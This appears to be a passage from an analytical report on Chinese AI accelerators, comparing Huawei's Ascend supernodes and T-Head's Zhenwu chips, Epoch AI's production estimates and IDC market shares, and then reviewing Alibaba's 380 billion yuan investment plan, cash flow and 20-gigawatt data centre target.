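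### The AL128 and Huawei's supernodes

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 is a cloud service built on the Atlas 900 A3, a machine with 384 of Huawei's 910C chips. The table shows the largest planned version of the Atlas 950, the successor to the Atlas 900 A3.

| | Panjiu AL128 | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 (maximum) | Source for Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
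| Chips | 128 | 384 | 8,192 | Xu |
| Cabinets | 1, double width | 16 | 160 | Patel and colleagues, Xu |
| Chips in one full-speed group | 64 (probably) | 384 | varies with distance | Epoch AI |
| Memory | 18.4 TB | 49 TB | 1,152 TB | calculated, Xu |
| Memory bandwidth | **not published** | 1,229 TB/s | 32,768 TB/s | calculated |
| Peak speed | **not published** (38 to 91 PFLOPS in FP16, estimated) | 300 PFLOPS in FP16 | 8,000 PFLOPS in FP8 | Patel and colleagues, Xu |
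| Link bandwidth, all chips | 102 TB/s | 307 TB/s | 16,300 TB/s | calculated, Xu |
| Power | **not published** | 4.1 times Nvidia's NVL72 | not given | Patel and colleagues |

The CloudMatrix links six times as many chips at full speed as one of the AL128's groups. The larger group helps most with large mixture-of-experts models, because spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer to hold and run, which partly compensates for its low speed. Training benefits more from the larger group than running models does. Many customers who only run models would gain little from it, because a group of 64 M890s can already hold a model with two trillion parameters and hundreds of long sessions.

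The CloudMatrix's size is a drawback. Twelve of its racks hold 32 chips each, another four hold only switches, and the system needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. It uses 2.5 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's NVL72. Patel and colleagues don't consider the power use a serious obstacle in China, which has plenty of electricity but too few chips. The AL128 is more compact and needs no cables within a group.

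The Atlas 950 has 8,192 chips, but according to Epoch AI, Huawei cannot connect that many at full speed. It instead arranges them in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024, and eight pods in the system. Each chip can send 1 TB per second into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published how much bandwidth remains between distant chips. T-Head also groups its chips in 64s, so the two designs differ mainly in how well they connect these groups.

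Huawei has so far shown only a smaller version of the Atlas 950 in public. The system it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. By September, Huawei described the Atlas 950 as in large-scale commercial use but did not say which size.

Accounts of that announcement also disagree about which system Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 of. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) says it is the 910C system, and 华尔街见闻's *华为全联接大会* (2026) says it is the 950. The 910C is far more likely. A thousand 910C systems contain 384,000 chips, but a thousand Atlas 950s of the size shown in July would contain over a million 950DTs, several times as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

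### Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. To get this figure, it first estimates how many chips Huawei can make from each source of memory, the component Huawei lacks most. It then converts those chips into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. For the 910C, which doesn't support FP8, it uses FP16 speeds.

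The 950 does 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8, so it counts as about half an H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The chip numbers in the table come from Epoch AI, and the last two columns apply its method to the speeds above.

| Chip | Source of the memory | Chips in 2026 | H100s per chip | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Cheaper memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
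| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

The total matches Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's production at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is 3.8% of that, with an uncertainty range that goes up to 6%. The comparison is with Nvidia's worldwide production, not its much smaller sales in China.

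Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip, but the 910C scores higher on Epoch's own measure, at 0.79 H100s to the 950's 0.51. The comparison with half an H100 is correct for FP8 but understates Huawei's performance for FP16.

The chip total is fairly well supported. It agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, and Epoch AI's 2025 figure of 800,000 is close to IDC's count of 812,000. The breakdown by memory source has much weaker support. To estimate smuggling, Epoch AI took the unusually high revenue of two Samsung distributors, assumed the excess came from restricted HBM at $15 per GB, and attributed 80% of it to Huawei. It calls this estimate highly speculative. The Institute for Progress figure cited earlier, 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, is equivalent to about 160,000 to 400,000 H100s, less than half of Epoch AI's total.

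Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Nvidia has access to about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei would in 2026, falling to 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then Nvidia's chips will do nine times as much computing per GB of memory as Huawei's, so the slower speed of Huawei's chips will account for more of the gap.

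Huawei's 950DT compares better with Nvidia's B300 when price is considered. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The Huawei chip could be reasonable value for a customer who mostly generates text, if the assumed prices are right.

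### What this implies for T-Head

If memory limits Huawei this much, it probably limits T-Head more. Epoch AI assumes that in 2026 Huawei gets 75% of the HBM from CXMT, China's main memory maker, and all of it from a smaller company, XMC, which makes a tenth as much. Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu, Biren and others share the rest. The size of that remainder follows from the 240,000 chips that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI assumes have 96 GB each:

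240,000 × 96 GB ≈ 23 million GB for Huawei

23 million GB ÷ 0.85 ≈ 27 million GB from CXMT

27 million GB × 25% ≈ 6.8 million GB for everyone else

The memory that Epoch AI estimates CXMT will produce would be enough for only about 47,000 M890s, even if T-Head got all of it. In the spring of 2026, T-Head was delivering about that many Zhenwu chips a month. Either T-Head depends heavily on foreign memory, or Epoch AI has underestimated CXMT's production or T-Head's share of it.

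Some evidence suggests that T-Head gets more HBM than Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI gives Huawei 80% of the 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 controls, which leaves 2.6 million for all its rivals. But the 560,000 Zhenwu chips shipped by April 2026 would contain about 3.4 million stacks, if each 810E has six. Unless T-Head had another source, Huawei had at least 800,000 fewer stacks than Epoch AI estimates, enough for about 80,000 of its 910Cs after packaging losses.

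Huawei also works around the shortage with the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM and makes up half the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. T-Head has not publicly tried this approach and currently sells the M890 for every kind of work. It could make a similar chip for processing prompts and keep its HBM for chips that generate answers. Alibaba would be a natural customer because it could route requests between the two kinds of chip in its own data centres.

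If SMIC makes T-Head's chips, T-Head faces the same manufacturing limits as Huawei. SMIC's newest process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only 20%. Most of the gains on Huawei's roadmap must therefore come from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which increase the risk of defects. T-Head would have to rely on the same methods, making a threefold gain every generation hard to sustain.

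### Shipments and market shares

IDC's counts for 2025 are in *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (Khaleej Times), and those for the first half of 2026 are in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026). Some cells in the table are calculated from IDC's totals and rounded shares.

| Company | Chips, 2025 | Share | Chips, first half of 2026 | Share |
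|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 7% | about 141,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Whole market | 4,000,000 | 100% | 2,008,000 | 100% |

T-Head is second among Chinese companies in both periods, but it has gained very little from Nvidia's decline. Its shipments in the first half of 2026 were only about 6% above its half-yearly average for 2025, compared with increases of 41% for Huawei and about 70% for Cambricon. The M890 came too late to affect these figures much, so the second half of the year will be a better test of T-Head's growth.

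IDC counted about 406,000 T-Head chips from the start of 2025 to June 2026, but T-Head says it had shipped 560,000 by April. Either T-Head delivered more than 150,000 chips before 2025, or IDC's count leaves some out, perhaps those delivered within Alibaba.

Other firms define the market differently. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million "high-end" accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, and that Huawei will have over half the domestic market. This implies about 900,000 shipments in 2025, little more than half of IDC's 1.65 million, so DIGITIMES must exclude many weaker chips. The brokerage Bernstein gave Nvidia and Huawei about 40% each for 2025 and predicted 8% and 50% for 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (2026), which does not define these shares. They may be shares of revenue,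 but 8% for the whole year looks too low by any measure, since Nvidia had 34% in the first half.

Unit counts are misleading because the chips differ so much in performance. At Epoch AI's average of 0.59 H100s per chip, Huawei's 572,000 chips equal about 336,000 H100s. If T-Head's 141,000 chips were mostly 810Es, at 119 to 237 TFLOPS each, they equal 17,000 to 34,000 H100s. Huawei's lead over T-Head would then be ten- to twentyfold in computing power, compared with fourfold in units. That lead will shrink as M890s replace the 810E.

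The problem is worse for Nvidia because IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. If all 678,000 were H20s, their combined computing power equals that of 101,000 H100s, and Huawei supplied about three times as much in China. If they were H200s, they equal 678,000 H100s, twice Huawei's total. If they were Blackwells, they equal about 1.7 million. The count presumably includes a mixture, so the table's ranking of the top two companies is weak evidence of which one supplied more computing power.

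### Who buys from Huawei and who buys from T-Head

Huawei makes money from AI mainly by selling hardware, a strategy Xu stated in 2025 and his colleague Wang Tao repeated a year later. In principle, anyone in China can buy its cards or whole supernodes. By September 2025, Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip machines for over 20 customers, including internet, telecoms and manufacturing companies.

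But Huawei also sells cloud services, so a rival cloud company that buys Ascend chips is buying from a competitor. It relies on that competitor for software fixes and has to worry about its priority for deliveries when chips are short. Baidu and Tencent, which both sell cloud services, have still bought the 910B, according to CSET. Cloud companies' hesitation also matters less while good chips are scarce, because buyers have little choice of seller and Huawei admits it can't meet demand.

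T-Head has an advantage over start-ups because its parent, Alibaba, is one of China's largest users of AI chips. Invest in China's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia who credited T-Head's high shipments partly to "massive internal demand." Alibaba's orders give T-Head a predictable volume, and T-Head's engineers can tune the chip and Qwen together, while a start-up has to find customers first.

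Outside Alibaba, T-Head faces the same distrust as Huawei, and perhaps more. Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu compete with Alibaba in cloud services and AI models, and Alibaba has said T-Head's best chips will go first to training its own models and to close partners. None of the three is among the customers named above. T-Head has had more success with companies that compete with Alibaba in only one area. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a rival to Qwen, runs on M890 supernodes, and China Telecom, which has its own cloud, uses Zhenwu chips.

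Alibaba announced on 10 November 2026 that it would list T-Head separately in Hong Kong, partly to strengthen its ties with customers and suppliers, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI chip unit T-Head files for Hong Kong IPO*. The sale could raise $2 billion to $3 billion, The Standard (2026) reports. A separate listing may reassure some buyers, but Alibaba has not decided how large a stake it will keep.

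The two companies' software also differs. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, called CANN, dates from 2018 and has its own way of programming the chip, so developers had to rewrite their Nvidia code. T-Head's software compiles most CUDA source code directly, which makes it easier to switch at first. However, CANN has many more users, whose complaints help Huawei find its faults. Huawei (2026) says that all of CANN is now open source and works with common tools such as PyTorch, Triton and vLLM. The 950 can also run code written in CUDA's style, which earlier Ascends could not. But Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek could not complete a training run of its R2 model on Ascends, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. There is no comparable public account of a failure on T-Head's chips, but far fewer outsiders have tried to train a large model on them. A company with a lot of CUDA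 code would probably find T-Head easier to adopt, while one that wants experienced engineers and finished examples would do better with Huawei.

### The V900, the J900 and Huawei's next chips

T-Head originally planned the V900 for the third quarter of 2027 and the J900 for a year later. On 22 September 2026 it moved the V900 forward to the first quarter of 2027, five days after Huawei had moved its Ascend 960DT to the same quarter. dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) gives Huawei's old date as the third quarter, but Xu had announced the 960 for the fourth, so Huawei moved the launch forward by three quarters.

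The V900 figures below come from T-Head's specification sheet, as reported in *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip*, and the Huawei figures come from Tom's Hardware.

| | Zhenwu V900 | Ascend 960DT | Ascend 960PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned release | Q1 2027 | Q1 2027 | Q3 2027 |
| Memory | 216 GB | 288 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | **not published** | 9.6 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s |
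| Peak speed in FP8 | **not published** | 2,000 TFLOPS | 2,000 TFLOPS |
| Peak speed in FP4 | **not published** | 4,000 TFLOPS | 8,000 TFLOPS |
| Inter-chip bandwidth | 1,200 GB/s | 2,200 GB/s | 2,200 GB/s |

Eddie Wu called the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China today. TechRadar's *Alibaba wants to expand data center capacity past 20 GW by 2032* disputes this, correctly noting that the V900 has less memory and slower links than the 960DT. The 960DT probably has faster memory too, since even nine HBM3 stacks at full speed would give the V900 only 7.4 TB per second. But T-Head claimed only that the V900 is the most powerful Chinese chip in computing performance, which TechRadar's comparison doesn't test.

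Alibaba says the V900 has three times the performance of the M890. If this refers to peak speed, estimates for the M890 imply that the V900 would do 900 to 2,136 TFLOPS in FP16, more than the 910C's 781. In FP8 it would do 1,800 to 4,272 TFLOPS, well above the 950's 1,000. It would also beat the 960DT's 2,000 on all but the lowest of the five M890 estimates.

The claim may well be right about arithmetic, but it depends on a factor of three that Alibaba has not explained. For the M890, that figure later turned out to describe training performance in particular fields. SMIC's slow progress also makes a threefold rise in peak speed within a year look difficult. But T-Head redesigned the part of the chip that multiplies matrices in FP8 and FP4, so the gain could be largest in those formats.

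The word "today" is harder to defend, because nobody could buy a V900 in September 2026, and the 960DT should also be out by the time anyone can. The 960DT looks like the better chip for generating long answers, where memory bandwidth limits the speed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which smugglers have brought into China, are faster than even the highest estimate for the V900.

Both companies have also announced maximum cluster sizes, which are 500,000 V900s for Alibaba and 256,000 cards for Huawei's Atlas 950. These are design limits rather than orders. Half a million V900s would need 108 million GB of HBM, about four times CXMT's 2026 output under Epoch AI's assumptions. If each chip used 700 watts, the rating of Nvidia's H200, the chips alone would use 350 megawatts. Huawei has scaled back its planned Ascend 960 supernode from 15,488 chips in its 2025 roadmap to 4,096 in the version it announced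 in September 2026. According to 华尔街见闻, that system goes on sale in the third and fourth quarters of 2027, well after the chip.

T-Head still plans the J900 for the third quarter of 2028 and has published no specifications for it. The early V900 leaves a gap of six quarters before the J900, despite the promise of a new chip every year. Huawei plans the Ascend 970 for 2028, with 4,000 TFLOPS in FP8, and the 980 for 2029. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. If the highest estimate of the V900's performance is right, the J900 could match the 970 in FP8 even if it were slightly slower than the V900. If the lowest is right, it would have to be 2.2 times as fast as the V900.

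## The 380 billion yuan investment plan

Alibaba will almost certainly spend more than the 380 billion yuan it promised in February 2025. By the end of September 2026, its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as servers and data centres) had reached 268.8 billion yuan, or 71% of the promised amount after seven of the plan's twelve quarters. Its cloud revenue is growing quickly, but the spending has pushed its cash flow well below zero, and in November it said it might scale back its longer-term plans.

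### What Alibaba promised

Alibaba made the formal commitment in a single sentence of a stock exchange filing, which gave 380 billion yuan as a minimum. The Star's *Alibaba to invest more than $52 billion in AI* (2025) noted that the company had mentioned such plans when it released its results the previous Friday, but had not given a figure.

China Daily's *Alibaba to invest $53 billion in cloud, AI infrastructure* (2025) said the money was for hardware, so it buys things like chips, servers, networks and data centres. The article called it the largest such investment by a private Chinese company. Alibaba did not say how it would divide the money between AI and ordinary cloud services, between its own chips and other companies', or between China and other countries. It also gave no starting date, so the three years could end in December 2027 or a few months later. The filing classes the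 plan as a forward-looking statement, which Alibaba has no duty to update.

The 380 billion yuan probably excludes two large costs of AI, researchers' salaries and rent for other companies' computers, because accountants normally treat both as operating expenses. The rent matters for Alibaba, which seems to have trained its best models on rented Nvidia chips abroad.

*Alibaba will invest $28 billion in the cloud* (Huang, 2020) reported a similar earlier plan to spend 200 billion yuan on cloud infrastructure over three years. If Alibaba carried out that plan, those three years account for more than half of its AI and cloud spending in the decade before 2025, which the company says totaled less than 380 billion yuan.

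The plan's dollar value depends on the exchange rate. The Star converted it to $52.44 billion, at about 7.25 yuan to the dollar, while Alibaba rounded to $53 billion. The yuan has since risen. At about 6.70 to the dollar, the rate in Alibaba's results for September 2026, 380 billion yuan is worth $56.7 billion.

### Spending so far

The table shows Alibaba's capital expenditure in billions of yuan, taken from its quarterly results. The fourth column shows what the running total would be if Alibaba spent the 380 billion evenly over twelve quarters, at 31.7 billion each. Free cash flow is roughly the cash a company earns from its business minus its capital expenditure.

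| Quarter ending | Capital expenditure | Running total | Even pace | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 31.7 | +3.7 |
| June 2025 | 38.7 | 63.3 | 63.3 | −18.8 |
| September 2025 | 31.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | −21.8 |
| December 2025 | 29.0 | 123.8 | 126.7 | +11.3 |
| March 2026 | 26.9 | 150.7 | 158.3 | −17.3 |
| June 2026 | 67.7 | 218.4 | 190.0 | −44.7 |
| September 2026 | 50.5 | 268.8 | 221.7 | −34.5 |

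Alibaba's spending was slightly behind schedule when it presented the M890 in May 2026. The company then spent 118.2 billion yuan in six months, which put it 47 billion yuan ahead of schedule by the end of September. If the three-year plan began in April 2025, Alibaba had by then spent 244.2 billion yuan, or 64% of the planned 380 billion, halfway through the period.

Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) gives the June figure as 67.678 billion yuan. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) gives 67.768 billion, which must be a typo with two digits swapped.

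Alibaba attributed the jump in June partly to the timing of its purchases and partly to higher prices for many chip components, so not all of it meant more computing power. Alibaba also bought more general-purpose processors (CPUs) because it expects customers to run more AI agents, which use ordinary computers for their tools. According to 饶, component prices and CPUs contributed to the September figure too.

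Capital expenditure also covers non-AI items such as ordinary cloud servers and office buildings. The best evidence on the mix is Alibaba's *Announcement of the September Quarter 2025 Results and Interim Results*, in which its finance chief, Xu Hong, put spending on AI and cloud infrastructure at about 120 billion yuan over four quarters. Total capital expenditure in that time was about 127 billion yuan, assuming that the figure for the first quarter was close to the difference between operating and free cash flow. AI and cloud would then make up about 95% of the total, which would put spending under the plan at around 255 billion yuan so far. The amount spent on AI alone is unknown.

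Alibaba is one of the biggest spenders on AI in China, but it spends far less than the largest American companies. Its capital expenditure in 2025 was 123.8 billion yuan (about $17.7 billion), less than a quarter of Chan's figure for Microsoft's AI spending that year.

### Going beyond 380 billion

By August 2026, Mint's *Alibaba’s profit dives 75% after amping up AI spending, shares fell 3%* had reported that Eddie Wu would take Alibaba's investment "well beyond" the planned 380 billion yuan, but it gave no new total.

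If Alibaba keeps spending 59 billion yuan a quarter, its average since April 2026, its total will pass 380 billion by March 2027 and reach about 564 billion by the end of 2027. It would miss the original target by then only if it cut its spending by more than 60%.

### The business case

The table shows the results of Alibaba's cloud division, which earns most of the income from this equipment. The profit shown is adjusted EBITA, which is operating profit after deducting server depreciation but before deducting share-based pay and some write-downs. The figures include T-Head from June 2026.

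| Quarter ending | Cloud revenue (billion yuan) | Growth over a year | Adjusted EBITA (billion yuan) | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 30.1 | 18% | 2.4 | 8% |
| June 2025 | 33.4 | 26% | 3.0 | 9% |
| September 2025 | 39.8 | 34% | 3.6 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 43.3 | 36% | 3.9 | 9% |
| March 2026 | 41.6 | 38% | 3.8 | 9% |
| June 2026 | 48.4 | 45% | 5.6 | 12% |
| September 2026 | 61.0 | 53% | 8.8 | 14.5% |

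Alibaba's growth and margin have both risen, although companies that expand quickly often accept lower margins. Revenue from AI products grew even faster, from 9.0 billion yuan in the March quarter of 2026 to 12.4 billion in the June quarter and 17.9 billion in the September quarter.

饶 calls AI the most important source of the cloud division's growth. That is plausible, but AI may account for less than half of that growth. Alibaba reports that AI revenue at least doubled over the year, so it rose by at least 9.0 billion yuan, while the division's total revenue rose by about 21 billion. Some of the remaining growth may come from AI customers who need ordinary storage and processors.

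Wu's long-term goal is $100 billion in yearly cloud revenue from outside customers by the fiscal year ending in March 2031, with a profit margin above 20%, according to HK01's *阿里ADR先升後跌 季度資本性支出飆六成 管理層擬降支出目標*. Mint describes this as a fivefold increase in five years, which requires 38% annual growth. Alibaba's lowered forecast for the next fiscal year, 30 to 45%, is still compatible with the goal. Profit would be at least $20 billion a year, about ten times the division's profit in the fiscal year to March 2026.

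### Does the computing pay for itself in three years?

According to 饶, Wu has said that Alibaba must invest before it can grow, and that the company expects to recover the cost of AI computing within three years. Alibaba has not published the calculation behind this estimate, but its accounts can be used to check it roughly.

Between the June quarters of 2025 and 2026, the cloud division's profit rose by 3.2 billion yuan, counting T-Head in both. Depreciation reduces this profit but costs no cash, so it has to be added back. For the whole group, depreciation and a few related items rose by 4.9 billion yuan. If all of that increase belongs to the cloud division, its new equipment brought in:

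3.2 + 4.9 = 8.1 billion yuan more per quarter, or 32.5 billion per year

Alibaba's capital expenditure in the four quarters to March 2026, which paid for most of that equipment, was 126.1 billion yuan:

126.1 ÷ 32.5 ≈ 3.9 years

This is slightly longer than Wu's three years. Some of the money replaced old servers or paid for offices, so the additional equipment may have paid for itself faster. But the estimate counts all the growth in profit as a return on new equipment, including any that came from higher prices or better software, and it leaves out taxes and interest. Wu's claim is optimistic for the cloud division as a whole, though it could well be true of AI servers that customers keep busy.

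The result depends heavily on how much customers use the equipment and what they pay. In the next table, a server costs 100 yuan, earns 60 yuan a year, and needs 25 yuan a year for electricity, staff and upkeep. These numbers are invented so that the first case roughly matches Wu's claim.

| Case | Cost | Revenue per year | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's claim holds | 100 | 60 | 2.9 years |
| Rental prices fall by 10% a year | 100 | 60 in the first year | 3.7 years |
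| Customers use a third less | 100 | 40 | 6.7 years |
| In-house chips, same revenue | 80 | 60 | 2.3 years |
| In-house chips, a quarter less revenue | 80 | 45 | 4.0 years |

The third case is the most dangerous, because most running costs continue when a server is idle. It is unlikely while customers want more computing power than Alibaba can supply, but the risk will grow once all the large Chinese cloud companies have finished expanding.

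The cost with in-house chips is 80 yuan, assuming that accelerators make up half the price of a server and that T-Head's are 40% cheaper, which is the saving reported for the parts of an earlier card. A cheaper chip pays back sooner only if it earns almost as much. Customers will pay less for a slower chip, and the last row shows that this can cancel out the saving.

Alibaba's accounts also give some indication of T-Head's finances. When the company moved T-Head into the cloud division in 2026, it recalculated the division's results for the June quarter of 2025. Adding T-Head raised revenue by only 20 million yuan and reduced profit by 535 million. T-Head apparently made a loss at the time and sold almost nothing except to Alibaba Cloud. For the following quarter, the recalculated profit is about 400 million yuan higher than the original, so T-Head may have suddenly become profitable, although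 other changes in the accounts could explain part of the difference.

Alibaba as a whole seems to do worse on this test. Some of the cloud division's revenue comes from other parts of the company, including the division that develops Qwen and runs the Qwen app. That division lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, which Alibaba attributed to investment in AI and the rising cost of running the app. Together, the two divisions lost 1.7 billion yuan, down from 8.2 billion in the June quarter, so they are getting close to a combined profit.

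### The strain on cash

Free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the September 2026 quarter and minus 122 billion over the seven quarters in the first table. Weaker operating cash flow, rather than AI, was the main cause at first, accounting for 87 billion of the 120 billion yuan year-on-year fall in free cash flow in the fiscal year to March 2026. Alibaba blamed quick commerce, the delivery of meals and groceries within about an hour, where it was fighting an expensive price war.

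This has since reversed. Alibaba earned 26% more operating cash from April to September 2026 than in the same months of 2025, but its free cash outflow nearly doubled to 79.1 billion yuan. Capital expenditure now explains all of the deterioration. Part of the increase in operating cash came from cloud customers who paid in advance. This suggests that computing power is scarce, but it also means Alibaba will not collect that money later.

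Negative cash flow is consistent with Wu's claim about payback. Suppose a company invests 100 yuan every year and gets back a third of each investment in each of the following three years. Its cash flow is minus 100 yuan in the first year, minus 67 in the second, minus 33 in the third and zero in the fourth. If it instead raises its investment by half every year, its cash flow gets worse each year, even though it recovers each investment within three years.

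To fund the spending, Alibaba has borrowed and sold shares. In the September quarter of 2025 it raised about 32 billion yuan from two kinds of bonds that investors can exchange for shares. In August 2026 it sold new shares in Hong Kong for HK$80 billion, and 饶 reports that all the proceeds are for AI, mainly infrastructure. cash.ch's *Chinesischer KI-Boom* puts the sale at about $10.2 billion. That is roughly 68 billion yuan, about as much as Alibaba's capital expenditure in the June quarter.

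At the same time, Alibaba has returned less money to shareholders. It spent $815 million on buying back shares in the June quarter of 2025 and $253 million in the next. It seems to have bought none in the December quarter, because the nine-month total in Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) equals the sum of the first two quarters. It resumed purchases in the June quarter of 2026 but spent only $162 million. The dividend also fell, from about $4.7 billion in 2025 to $2.5 billion in 2026.

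Alibaba had substantial reserves at the end of September 2026, with 487.9 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments, down from 597.1 billion in March 2025. The 2026 figure does not subtract Alibaba's debts, and it would have been about 420 billion without the share sale.

### What investors doubt and how Alibaba answers

Alibaba's shares were down 2.8% in Hong Kong on the afternoon after the announcement, Chen reported in *Alibaba Sinks After CEO Says Chinese Firm Will Invest USD52 Billion*. By November 2026 they had fallen more than 43% since the start of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alibaba’s AI Outlook Draws Mixed Analyst Views*. cash.ch puts the company's market value at around $200 billion, less than half what it was a year earlier.

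The investment plan is only one reason for this fall. Chinese consumers are spending cautiously, and revenue from merchants' advertising and fees, long Alibaba's main source of profit, has fallen for two quarters in a row. cash.ch also mentions doubts that the company can get enough advanced chips to train and run its next models.

Alibaba may also be unable to charge enough for AI. Mint points out that Chinese companies still offer most of their models free or very cheaply, and that Alibaba published the parameters of Qwen3.8-Max, its largest model at the time. Customers can therefore run it on a competitor's computers. But a model with 2.4 trillion parameters needs so much hardware that most companies will rent it, and Alibaba hopes they will rent it from Alibaba Cloud. This strategy makes the return on the 380 billion yuan depend more on renting out computing power and less on selling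 access to models.

Analysts Catherine Lim and Jason Zhu, quoted by Mint, expected the end of the delivery war to improve Alibaba's cash flow, but warned that record capital spending might use up much of the gain. As of the September quarter, their forecast has been correct.

Management's main answer is the growth in cloud revenue and margins, but it has also changed its tone on spending. In November 2025 Xu said that Alibaba was reinvesting its profits and free cash flow and that its near-term profitability would fluctuate. A year later he promised "disciplined investments" with a focus on the return on capital, and said Alibaba was aiming for positive free cash flow. This is a modest concession to investors, since Wu had told them that AI growth would come before short-term profit.

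According to Asianet Newsable, 39 of 41 analysts still rate the shares "buy" or better. Barclays, Citi and Jefferies lowered their price targets in November, but Barclays' new target of $155 was still 86% above the market price. That gap suggests that analysts and investors disagree widely about what the new data centres will earn.

### The 20-gigawatt target and its possible reduction

On 22 September 2026 Alibaba announced that it would expand its cloud data centres to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032. Operators often measure a data centre's size by the electricity it can supply, which doesn't show how much computing its chips do. The Daily Upside's *Can Alibaba Become a Serious Hyperscaler?* cites McKinsey's estimate that all of China had about 20 gigawatts at the end of 2025, out of 82 worldwide. Microsoft has about 12 gigawatts and plans to reach 38 by 2032, so Alibaba would still have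 about half as much.

The target was far more ambitious than the 2025 plan. Even at its recent pace of 59 billion yuan a quarter, Alibaba would spend almost 1.5 trillion yuan by the end of 2032, nearly four times 380 billion. The target would also require many more chips. If an accelerator uses 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling use as much again, 10 gigawatts would power about seven million accelerators, while T-Head had shipped 560,000 by April 2026. Wu said at the announcement that supply was limiting how fast Alibaba could expand, according to dpa-AFX's *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip, Plans 20-Gigawatt Data Center Expansion* (2026).

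Alibaba cast doubt on the target 58 days after setting it. On 19 November, three days after Washington released its rule on rented chips, Wu told investors that changes in computing policy around the world would affect the company's data centre plans. 饶 reports that, on a first assessment, Alibaba might lower both its long-term target for computing capacity and its overall investment plan, though Wu did not say by how much.

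The reduction is unlikely to affect the original 380 billion yuan. Wu also said Alibaba would invest most heavily in 2027 and the first half of 2028, so any cuts will probably come later or affect sites abroad. Barclays called the smaller ambitions a possible "blessing in disguise", and Citi called the new outlook "pragmatic". Both views make sense for shareholders, since data centres without good chips would earn little. But Alibaba is considering the cuts because it may not be able to get the chips it wants, and it still says demand exceeds what it can supply.

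Wu expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, as T-Head's supply grows. Alibaba probably has enough cash to last until then. If its cash outflow stays at 39.6 billion yuan a quarter, the average since April 2026, it will use up about 277 billion by the end of June 2028 and have around 211 billion left, before dividends and debt repayments. If heavier investment raises the outflow by half, only about 72 billion would remain, and Alibaba would probably have to borrow more or sell shares again.
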